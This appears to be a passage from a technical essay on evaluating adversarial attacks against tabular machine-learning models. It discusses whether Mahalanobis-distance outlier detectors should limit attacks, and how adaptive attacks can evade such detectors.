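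This reply holds only if the real system checks for outliers or a person reviews them. The detector is then part of the system, so the evaluator can attack it together with the model and take the threshold from the detector instead of guessing what attackers prefer.

Detectors can also fail against an attacker who knows about them. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies images that change greatly while the model's label stays the same. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance in the model's internal features caught 100% of them at first. When the attack added that distance to its objective with a small weight, detection fell to 0%. The attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time, and the changes to the images were as large as before. A second detector, fitted to separate data, failed in the same way.

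That result doesn't carry over directly to a distance computed on a table's columns. A neural network can map a strange image to ordinary internal features, so the attacker gave up nothing by staying below the threshold. When the detector measures the inputs themselves, staying below the threshold confines the attacker to an ellipse, and the attack loses any success that depended on moving outside it.

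Another argument for excluding records far from the data is that nobody may know whether the model's decision on them is wrong, and an unusual combination may break a rule that no one has written down. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) treats departure from the data as a fault in an attack and gives examples that FGSM produced on the Adult census table. These concerns are a good reason to check unusual records but a weak reason to exclude them all. If the concern is an unwritten rule, finding that rule would exclude the impossible records and keep the rare ones.

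A security evaluation should therefore use exact rules and the mutability mask to define feasibility, and let correlation restrict the attack only where something in the system enforces it. An evaluator can still run the search twice, with and without the Mahalanobis limit. If feasible success is high only without the limit, the model's weakness lies in rare combinations of feature values, and an outlier check might help. If feasible success is high in both runs, such a check would catch few of the attacks.
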